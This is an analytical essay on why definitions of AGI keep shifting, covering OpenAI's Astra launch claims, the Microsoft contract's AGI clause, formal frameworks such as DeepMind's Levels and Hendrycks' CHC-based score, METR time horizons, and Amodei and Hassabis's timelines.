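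Its table gives each test, what the test evaluates and how Astra did. The society drew on the Turing test and on tests of robots, video games, scientific discovery and driving. The table lists only "Prior GPT evidence", not results from Astra, for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot account for. The society says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other abilities that researchers have proposed.

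This is a good way to find gaps in the evidence, but it can't show which gaps matter. Whether Astra needs to drive a car depends on the definition of AGI, and the society was comparing tests because Brockman and Huang had not given one.

The society's most useful warning was that abilities shown across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. Within days of the two men's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had then formalised and verified it.

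That objection is strong against the claim that Astra is AGI, but weaker against Brockman's "we're there", which could refer to everything OpenAI had built. The Charter's use of the plural "systems" fits that reading.

### Disagreements about Astra and about the word

If two people expect the same performance from Astra on every task but disagree about whether it is AGI, they disagree only about the word. The September arguments were partly about the word and partly about how well Astra would perform.

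| Who | What they look for | View of current models | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of tasks | AGI, as were earlier language models | The word |
| Joscha Bach | Learning and reasoning better than people, from far less text | Not AGI | Mostly the word |
| Ben Goertzel | A creative spark, among other things | Still lacking | Partly the system |
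| Gary Marcus | Eight of ten very different tasks | Sceptical | Mostly the system |
| ARC Prize | Any human skill, learned as efficiently as people learn it | Progress, but no claim of AGI | Both |

Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree about every result in this section. Bach objects to how much text the models needed, and nobody disputes the amount. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already answered this kind of objection in 2023, when they wrote that if a system passes a well-made test, it should not be failed because of how it was built. Bach could reply that learning from little material is itself an ability, which one could test by giving a model a short textbook on an unfamiliar subject. He also sets a standard no human can meet, since he wants a system that learns "much better than us".

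Goertzel's disagreement with Altman is more clearly about what the model can do. Altman told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", and called this "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it still lacks a creative spark. Fried reports that Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. This is some evidence for Altman's view, though it is unclear from "helped" whose idea the improvement was.

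Marcus answered Huang with a test of ten tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage count success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had criticised Marcus for insisting that a robust AI needs built-in machinery for manipulating symbols. They should find this test a fairer challenge, because it measures what a system can do. Huang could answer it by showing which eight tasks Astra can complete.

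## Why do the definitions move?

Definitions of AGI change mainly because AI now meets some of them and fails others, so it has begun to matter which one a speaker means. Money affects the choice too, most visibly at OpenAI, whose contract with Microsoft gave the word a legal meaning for years. But that contract can't fully explain the changes, because Amodei and Hassabis have also changed their descriptions, and neither has a publicly known deal that depends on AGI.

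### The clause in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing power, and said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (OpenAI, 2019). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. He quotes a joke by the columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, says "bye" to its investors and writes them a cheque for their capped return.

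Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, and outsiders saw that power as leverage in negotiations.

A contract needs a firmer definition than the Charter's. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on one the year before. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises it as AI that outperforms humans at most commercially valuable work and generates about $100 billion for early investors. That sum was the most those investors could receive under the terms at the time. The profit condition therefore measured whether OpenAI could pay them in full, so a highly capable system that made no money would not have qualified as AGI.

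The wording Willison quotes required only that OpenAI's systems have "the ability to generate" the profits, so OpenAI didn't have to earn the money first. But somebody would have had to judge that the systems could generate it, while OpenAI was losing money and expected its first annual profit in 2029. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that is right, Microsoft would have lost less from an early declaration than the clause's reputation suggests.

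On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced new terms. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Verification would have had these effects:

- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and OpenAI would no longer have to offer its programming interface only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.
- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
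- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out. When Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, appeared on a podcast together, they did not share a definition or a timeline.

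It is also unclear whether the $100 billion threshold still applies. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone with a stake in the company received ordinary stock in the October restructuring. That stock rises in value with the business and has no maximum payout, whereas the reported threshold was based on a maximum payout. Yet in a February 2026 joint statement, which Willison quotes, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", though they have never published it.

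Two months later they removed the trigger. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stays the same, but the total is now capped. GeekWire reports that The Information put the cap at $38 billion. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

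The announcement doesn't mention AGI or what happened to Microsoft's rights to research methods. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. Brockman's remark at the September briefing about the contract supports their conclusion.

### Did OpenAI speak more freely afterwards?

The contract could have influenced OpenAI's leaders in two opposite ways. Under the old terms, AGI would have let OpenAI stop sharing revenue, so its leaders had a reason to announce AGI early and to lose interest in it after April 2026. But a careless claim could have started a fight with their largest backer, which would have been a reason to be careful until the clause was gone and to relax afterwards.

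The second account fits the record better. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" came 129 days after the revised deal, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman brought up the contract, which suggests he had once thought of a declaration as a legal act.

Altman, however, was already suggesting before April that AGI had arrived. In December 2025 he suggested that it had perhaps "whooshed by", and early in 2026 he told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built it. The October revision may have mattered more to him. It required a panel to verify AGI, so nobody could easily mistake a podcast remark for a declaration with legal force. He made the first of these remarks within about two months of the revision.

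Much else changed in the same period. OpenAI's models improved a great deal. Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in the company. Tech Trenches adds that OpenAI raised money in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion and confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially to go public. In the week of Astra's release, Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models, according to Fried. Any of this could have encouraged bolder talk. Tech Trenches is very critical of OpenAI, but it describes the dates as a sequence without inferring a motive, which seems right. With only one company's contract revision to study, and so many other changes at the same time, there is no way to isolate the contract's effect.

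Money could also influence the definitions without any clause. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, says that claims about AGI's transformative effects are central to the labs' pitch to investors. This is plausible but hard to test, because nearly any statement fits it. A lab leader can say that AGI has arrived to help sell the current model, or that it is still to come to help raise money for the next one. When Altman said at GPT-5's launch that the model was not AGI, he was hardly promoting it, but he was also telling investors to expect further progress.

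OpenAI's goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 is a clearer case of convenience. According to The Decoder, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said they would "define what that means" then, and would not try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. They may just be avoiding a tiresome argument, but setting the date now and the standard in 2028 will make the goal easier for OpenAI to meet.

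### The AI effect

In 2023, Altman attributed the changing definitions to the AI effect, people's tendency to stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. If this were the main cause, the bar for AGI would only rise, and it would do so soon after a system reached it.

In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes how the meaning of AGI shifted after ChatGPT. The word "general" originally set AGI apart from programs that did only one thing. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was clearly general in that sense, though it was below human level in most ways. People coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence" for systems like ChatGPT and kept using "AGI" for something better, rather than dropping the term or agreeing that AGI had arrived.

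Raising the bar is sometimes fair, though. Many people once expected that a program would need broad intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue did it in 1997 but could do nothing else, which showed that chess was a poor test of broad intelligence, so people were right to stop using it as one. Dropping the test would have been unfair if Deep Blue had turned out to be good at everything.

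The record fits the AI effect only in part. Hassabis's changing list is a weak example, because "all the cognitive capabilities" covered most of it from the start. The AI effect also can't explain why anyone would lower the bar, as Altman has done several times and as have other people who say that AGI is already here.

It is also hard to say how much AGI originally required. Toner quotes the first page of Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which defines it as a program that solves a variety of problems in a variety of domains and controls itself autonomously, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". Today's models plainly solve problems in many domains. It is less clear that they have worries, and someone who denies that they are AGI for that reason has not changed the definition.

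### Nearness

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared reaching AGI to making a long drive to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The region's borders are vague, but they matter only on arrival. A driver leaving Chicago can head west without deciding whether Santa Cruz counts as part of the Bay Area. Once the car reaches California, two passengers may agree about where they are but disagree about whether they have arrived.

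Toner makes a similar argument by comparing AGI to a fuzzy cloud. From far away, people can point at it and everyone knows roughly which way they mean. She thinks the best AI systems are now inside the cloud, past some people's definitions of AGI and well short of others'.

If nearness is the cause, people should have disagreed about definitions all along but started to care only recently. That is more or less what happened. Legg had helped to collect more than seventy definitions of intelligence before he co-founded DeepMind, and the lack of agreement did not stop him. Toner now points to serious people who announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that people who say AGI has arrived and people who say it is decades off often rely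 on overlapping evidence. We would expect this if they disagree about where AGI begins.

The closeness of AI systems to AGI also explains why definitions can become either stricter or looser, while the AI effect explains only why they become stricter. When systems are near the threshold, someone who wants to say AGI has arrived can choose a loose definition, and someone who wants to keep working toward it can choose a strict one.

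But the comparison can't account for quick reversals, because AI's distance from AGI didn't change in the few days between Altman's claim to Forbes and his retraction. It also assumes that AGI is a real destination, like the Bay Area. People who think AGI is a confused idea would say that the arguments over its definition are about something that doesn't exist.

Irving's comparison can also be tested on "superintelligence". Toner still finds that term useful, because AI is far enough from superintelligence that the details don't matter much. If closeness causes the disagreement over AGI, people should also start to disagree about superintelligence as systems approach it. They may have started already, since Altman described superintelligence in two different ways between August and December 2025.

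### Definitions that come apart

AI systems have jagged abilities, meaning they are very strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find easy. Toner points out that the differences between definitions would hardly matter if AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, because a system would then meet all the definitions at roughly the same time. With jagged abilities, years could pass between a system meeting the first definition and the last.

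OpenAI described AGI in two ways within about fifteen months. The Charter of April 2018 defined it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Microsoft announcement of July 2019, which Brockman signed, described a system that masters a field to "the world-expert level" and masters more fields than any one person, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". Probably nobody noticed a conflict, because no system was close to either description and both seemed to refer to the same distant machine.

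Read literally, the 2019 description and the Charter's definition are quite different. Hardly anyone is a world expert in more than two fields, so a system could meet the 2019 description by mastering three or four and be useless in most jobs. A system that was slightly better than the typical employee at most jobs would meet the Charter's definition without being a world expert in anything.

Judging by Astra's scores, OpenAI has come further towards the expert described in 2019 than towards the worker described in 2018. Tech Trenches reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws in software. It scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to office work, though that was about three times the previous model's 13.3%.

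OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, is closer to the Charter's definition of AGI. Tech Trenches found no GDPval score in either the launch announcement or the system card, the model's safety document. The omission is a little odd for a launch that ended with a welcome to the AGI era. But a high score would not have settled whether the model met the Charter's definition, because GDPval tests single tasks and most jobs last for months or years.

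If jaggedness is an important cause, the answer to whether AGI has arrived should change under definitions that depend on one ability and stay the same under definitions that require every ability. This explanation fits the record better than any other. The answer has consistently been "not yet" under both Amodei's long list and Hassabis's "all". Altman has tended to pick one thing at a time, such as doing a colleague's job, learning after release or solving quantum gravity, and his answers have gone back and forth. He could have been sincere each time, because a jagged system looks like AGI when judged on some abilities and nothing like it when judged on others.

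Jaggedness makes several definitions of AGI available, but it can't explain why a speaker picks one of them on a given day. Money may influence the choice, and so may the person asking the question.

### What the interview does

Interviewers often supply the definition themselves. In March 2026, Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang about AGI, which he defined as AI that could build a billion-dollar company. In September, TechSpot ran a headline saying Huang had "again" declared that AGI had arrived, which treated his March answer as an unqualified declaration. The headline omitted Fridman's definition and Huang's proviso that the company might soon fold, and his answer means something different without them.

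The strength of the claim can also vary within a single article. The headline on Fried's report of the Astra briefing attributes "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI, but in the first sentence Fried writes only that people could eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI, and Brockman said "I think it might be about this model".

Journalists also have to explain the term, usually in very few words. Jasmine Sun complains in *agi (disambiguation)* that news articles spell out the abbreviation, put a short definition between two dashes and move on. Shortening the definition can change it. Fortune's article on the Microsoft deal gives OpenAI's public definition as a system that can perform most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human". That limits the work to cognitive tasks, requires the system only to match humans and leaves out the Charter's requirement that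 it be autonomous. A reader of Fortune would therefore expect AGI sooner than a reader of the Charter, simply because Fortune's definition is easier to meet.

If improvised answers caused most of the movement, the leaders' written definitions would be much steadier than their spoken ones. Amodei's record fits this well, since he repeated his list almost word for word in two essays 15 months apart and loosened it mainly in conversation. OpenAI's record fits less well. Willison found the Charter's definition unchanged since at least March 2019, but the company published different descriptions in July 2019 (Curie, Turing and Bach) and 2023 ("generally smarter than humans"), and it had plenty of time to edit both. Hassabis has kept his main wording steady through dozens of conversations, so speaking live doesn't force leaders to improvise their definitions.

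### A label and a direction

Hanna and Bender think the idea of AGI is itself the problem. *The Myth of AGI* opens with a prediction by Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, that AGI is "coming very, very soon". He made it in January 2025 at the announcement of a large investment in AI infrastructure. In their view, the term's vagueness is useful to the people who raise and spend such sums. According to the introduction to their extract in Live Science, their book *The AI Con* treats the fanfare around AI as marketing that serves the interests of big technology companies. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that even "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies, though people use the idea to decide how to allocate resources.

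This is a stronger claim than that money distorts definitions of AGI. If Bender is right, the term never had a proper meaning to distort, and people who search for a better definition are wasting their time.

One hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, says that the book's picture of AI would have been accurate in 2020 but is now out of date, and that Hanna and Bender admit they don't use the technology. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI is mostly useless. It doesn't answer the criticism of the label, because a company can use an empty slogan to sell a product that works. But Hanna and Bender can't show that a word is empty just by showing who profits from it. Estate agents profit from calling a neighbourhood "up and coming" even when the description is accurate.

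A better reply is that a vague word can still describe a direction of change. Toner points out that love, justice and freedom are fuzzy concepts too, and people manage to use them. For AGI the direction was from narrow systems to general ones, and anyone can see that AI has moved that way without knowing where AGI begins. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that building an AI system still took a lot of manual engineering for each well-defined task. In a demonstration video that Fried describes, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it also searched for food and booked a tennis court.

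All three chief executives have also used the phrase "marketing term", but Altman applied it to the word "AGI" itself, Amodei to the hype around it, and Hassabis to the way rivals stretch a word he considers scientific. Only Altman's and Amodei's views are close to Hanna and Bender's, though OpenAI, Altman's company, has used the term more than any other company.

Toner accepts that "AGI" was once a useful term, but she thinks it stopped being useful as early as 2022. She objects to its vagueness when people are trying to plan together, because one may mean a model that already exists, another may mean AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third may mean a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. She doesn't mind vagueness in a phrase like "AGI-pilled", which describes a person who expects AI to become enormously important very soon.

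## Can a formal definition or a test hold the term still?

A formal definition can fix what a score means, but lab leaders don't have to use it, and researchers have published several conflicting ones. All are meant to make AGI precise enough to measure. They differ mainly in how they treat a system that is strong at some tasks and weak at others.

### DeepMind's levels

In November 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which replaces the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance compared with people. The other is generality, which is either narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) restate the percentile thresholds for performance in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

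| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

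Level 2 is harder to reach than it looks because systems are compared with skilled adults, so a Competent system has to translate as well as the median translator, not the median person. These levels measure the same abilities against a rising standard, while each of OpenAI's five levels tests a different ability.

Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. A lab could therefore have an Expert AGI that people use only as a consultant. That system would not count as AGI under OpenAI's Charter, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

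A tester places a general system by finding its percentile on each task and taking the highest level it reaches on most of them. Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on six tasks out of ten, the 60th on two and the 20th on the other two. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but it isn't even Competent if "most" means nine in ten, because it reaches the median on only eight tasks. The scheme doesn't specify which meaning applies, so two testers could agree on every result and still place the system two levels apart.

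In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the other axis, generality. They think it should also come in degrees, and they propose five, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. This seems right, since much of the argument about AGI concerns systems that fall between narrow and general.

The names of the levels also cause some confusion. Every general system from Level 1 up counts as some kind of AGI, so under this scheme AGI had already arrived in 2023. Listeners can't tell which level a lab leader means by "AGI" unless the leader includes the adjective, as in "Competent AGI."

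### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

DeepMind's second attempt, the 2026 paper by Burnell and colleagues, divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

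Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it can't have seen in training, and a third party would audit the results. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with no total.

This standard is easier to meet than "skilled adults" in fields where few people are skilled. A system that knows more medicine than most people who finished school may still know much less than a doctor.

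Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match "at least 50% of the human sample". That is true of each faculty separately, but the people the system beats at reasoning may not be the people it beats at memory. If the ten faculties were independent, a system exactly at the median on each would beat only one person in 1,024 on all of them (0.5¹⁰). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but probably still well below half. The claim is much safer for a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty. At most 1% of people would beat it on any one faculty, so at most 10% could beat it on at least one, and it would match the remaining 90% or more on all ten.

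The framework fits Hassabis's definition of AGI only partly. The paper repeats his phrase about all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and his physical requirement falls under generation, which includes control of a body or robot. But the researchers left creativity out of the ten faculties because they doubt that anyone can isolate it and measure it objectively. Hassabis's best-known test, whether a model could discover general relativity, is a test of creativity.

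So far the framework is mostly a plan. The paper gives profiles of hypothetical systems and reports large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When DeepMind announced the framework in March 2026, it also launched a contest to build the missing tests.

### 27% and 57%

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) went further in *A Definition of AGI* and scored real models. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and proficiency of its thinking. They score models on ten abilities drawn from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on how people's scores on different tests correlate, and which underlies most modern IQ tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI.

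| Ability (each out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

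Anyone can apply the definition by hand, because it specifies kinds of task and leaves the tester to find good examples. General knowledge, for instance, has five parts worth 2% each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. The tasks for storing memories include recalling the gist of a story later and sticking to a user's corrections over time.

When GPT-5 launched, two months before the paper came out, Altman said it wasn't AGI because it didn't keep learning. Its score of zero for storing memories is consistent with that. But both models are now old, and their totals are a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra would score.

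Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". The well-educated adult they compare AI against may never have held a job, so a score of 100% wouldn't show that a system meets the Charter's definition. A system could also do most paid work while failing their tests of rhythm and musical judgement.

### When the average hides a hole

A total makes models easy to compare, but it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Take two imaginary systems, with each ability marked out of 100:

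| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight abilities, each | 60 | 70 |
| Working memory | 60 | 40 |
| Storing long-term memories | 60 | 0 |
| **Average** | **60** | **60** |
| **Minimum** | **60** | **0** |

Judged by their average scores, A and B are equally close to AGI. Judged by their lowest scores, A is more than halfway there and B is at zero. If B's developers raise its eight best abilities from 70 to 80, its average rises to 68 and passes A's, but its lowest score is still zero.

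Which rule is better depends on whether the system can compensate for its weakness. B might make up for its poor memory by keeping a file of notes, in which case the minimum would understate its ability. If it can't, it will be a bad colleague however well it does mathematics, because it won't remember the previous day's work.

Fourati (2025) proposes a compromise in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. When p is 1, this gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more and the result moves toward the lowest score. Fourati then averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, his figure for its ordinary average, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

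The compromise also depends on an arbitrary number. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so a single zero should make the whole result zero. Fourati reports 16% for GPT-5 because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. His result corresponds to a millionth of full marks. Using a thousandth instead would give about 31% from the same test scores.

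Critics can make the same complaint about Hendrycks and colleagues' equal weights, since there is no obvious reason why speed should count as much as reasoning. The score also depends on the choice of ten abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that one standard version of the parent theory has sixteen broad abilities, and that the definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. If those six counted equally and GPT-5 scored nothing on them, its score would fall from 57% to about 36%.

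A good reply to the complaint about weights is that they don't change what it takes to score 100%. An average reaches 100% only when every ability does, and so does the minimum. But the weights do affect how close a system seems before then. With equal weights, for example, a system can score 90% without being able to store any memories. This is a problem because people argue about AGI before any system reaches 100%, and hardly anyone will wait for that score before announcing it.

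### Ten tasks and a bet

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage count how many tasks AI passes instead of weighting them. Their ten tasks, published on 30 December 2024, fall into three groups.

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; do much the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
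- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The very best:** write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

AI must complete eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. If it does, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Some tailoring to individual tasks is allowed, but not a completely separate system for each one. The intended limit is roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task.

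The first two groups contain only six tasks, so a winning AI must also do at least two from the third. If it failed at both books and screenplays, it would need both the discoveries and the proofs. Hardly any human could pass, so passing would be strong evidence of generality, but an AI that failed could still be as general as a typical person.

The bet leaves more to judgement than the percentages do. A panel that both men accept will have broad discretion to decide what counts as "Pulitzer-caliber". The proof task became more exact after a mathematician objected to it. A system now has to convert 20 out of 20 papers from a restricted set. The Oscar standard seems much harder to make exact.

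### Hours at 50%, minutes at 80%

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures something narrower than AGI and doesn't present it as a test for AGI. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

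The two figures can be far apart. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies them from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% and only 70 minutes at 80%. A stricter requirement can also change which model is ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon was 6.4 hours, about half that of Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon was about 90 minutes, longer than that of Opus 4.6. The margins of error overlap, so the reversal may be due to chance.

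Many jobs require a success rate far above 80%. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a time horizon of about 20 seconds. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, and METR declines to publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. But it does show how much a definition of AGI that includes the word "reliably" would depend on the success rate required.

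Huxiu attributed the same two figures, 12 hours and 70 minutes, to GPT-6 Astra and described them as how long the model can work independently. The attribution looks wrong because METR had last updated its list in May, before Astra came out. The description also seems wrong, since a horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster.

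METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that its horizons are closer to what a new hire could do than to what an experienced employee could. The gap between METR's results and real work may be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on those results with data on OpenAI's internal use of its models, and finds that the estimated horizons at 80% success are 33 times too long.

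### A test that needs replacing

Tests become less useful as models improve. When OpenAI announced Astra, it described three benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, as saturated. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Metavert notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

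Changing the tasks can change the results even when the models stay the same. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. If AGI had been defined as a three-hour horizon, GPT-5 would have met the definition on the new tasks but not on the old ones.

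METR published the old and new figures side by side, which makes this kind of change much less misleading than an unannounced one in an interview. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The stable doubling time is reassuring for measuring how fast AI is improving, but it helps less with judging whether AI has reached an AGI threshold, which depends on the horizon itself.

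In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful.

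Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid the problem of outdated tests by defining the abilities to test and letting testers use the best available questions. But two testers may then choose different questions and get different scores.

### Who is bound by the result?

No lab leader has to accept any of these definitions. Altman named no level, score or horizon in his forecast to TIME. Amodei has cited a METR estimate, but his definition of powerful AI doesn't use one. Hassabis comes closer, because he uses the same definition as his company's framework, but the framework doesn't specify what profile would be enough for AGI.

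A lab that adopted a formal definition or test might also control it. Aguilera Briones notes that DeepMind wrote the Levels and remains involved in choosing the benchmarks and certifying results, with no fixed procedure for revising either. The independent audit that Burnell and colleagues demand would help verify the results, but it would not prevent a later decision to change the faculties.

Still, a definition can be useful even if the leaders don't accept it. Outsiders can score any model a lab has released, and an interviewer who hears "AGI by 2028" can ask which of the ten faculties would still be below the human median. Marcus and Brundage did commit themselves, by making a bet with money and a deadline, though Brundage had left OpenAI two months earlier.

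## Can two leaders' dates be compared?

Listeners can compare two leaders' dates for AGI only roughly, because a gap between the dates may come from different definitions, different expectations about progress, or both. Amodei and Hassabis are the best pair to compare because they have discussed their dates together on stage twice, about a year apart.

### Paris and Davos

The more recent conversation was a half-hour session at Davos on 20 January 2026, according to dig.watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, began by reminding both men of what they had said in Paris in February 2025. Gee's *Letters #314/315* (2026) prints transcripts of both conversations.

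In Paris, Amodei guessed that in 2026 or 2027 there would be a model that could do "everything a human can do, at the level of a Nobel Laureate", across many fields. He also said it would do anything a human can do remotely, on tasks lasting minutes to months. Hassabis gave a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive capabilities would exist within five years.

Neither leader changed his forecast much at Davos. Amodei said his date would not turn out to be "that far off", and later said that AI "better than humans at everything" might be one to two years away, or a little longer. Hassabis stood by his estimate of a 50% chance by the end of the decade, but later in the session he described his timeline as five to ten years.

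The size of the gap between Amodei and Hassabis depends on which of these figures one uses. One to two years from January 2026 ends in January 2028, and five to ten years starts in January 2031, so the ranges are at least three years apart. But according to Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026), Amodei told Bloomberg that week that AI smarter than humans at almost everything was "pretty likely" within five years. Hassabis said 50% for roughly the same period, which is a much milder disagreement.

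### Their own explanation

Amodei attributed the gap to expected progress. He said it "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding", according to the World Economic Forum's machine-generated transcript (Gee's version lacks "on coding"). He meant a loop in which models good at coding and AI research help build the next model, which is better at both. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work, although making chips and training models would still take time.

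Hassabis agreed that the loop could work in coding and mathematics, where people can check an answer quickly. In the natural sciences, someone may have to make a compound and test it. He thought one or two ingredients might also be missing, such as the ability to think of a good question or theory. He also said he included robotics in AGI, which puts hardware in the loop and may slow it down.

Neither man said how many years of the gap came from the definition. Hassabis's reasons make this hard to work out, because he requires an AGI to be capable of invention and robotics and expects both to be difficult. In Paris he had said "We don't disagree too much" and then immediately given his definition.

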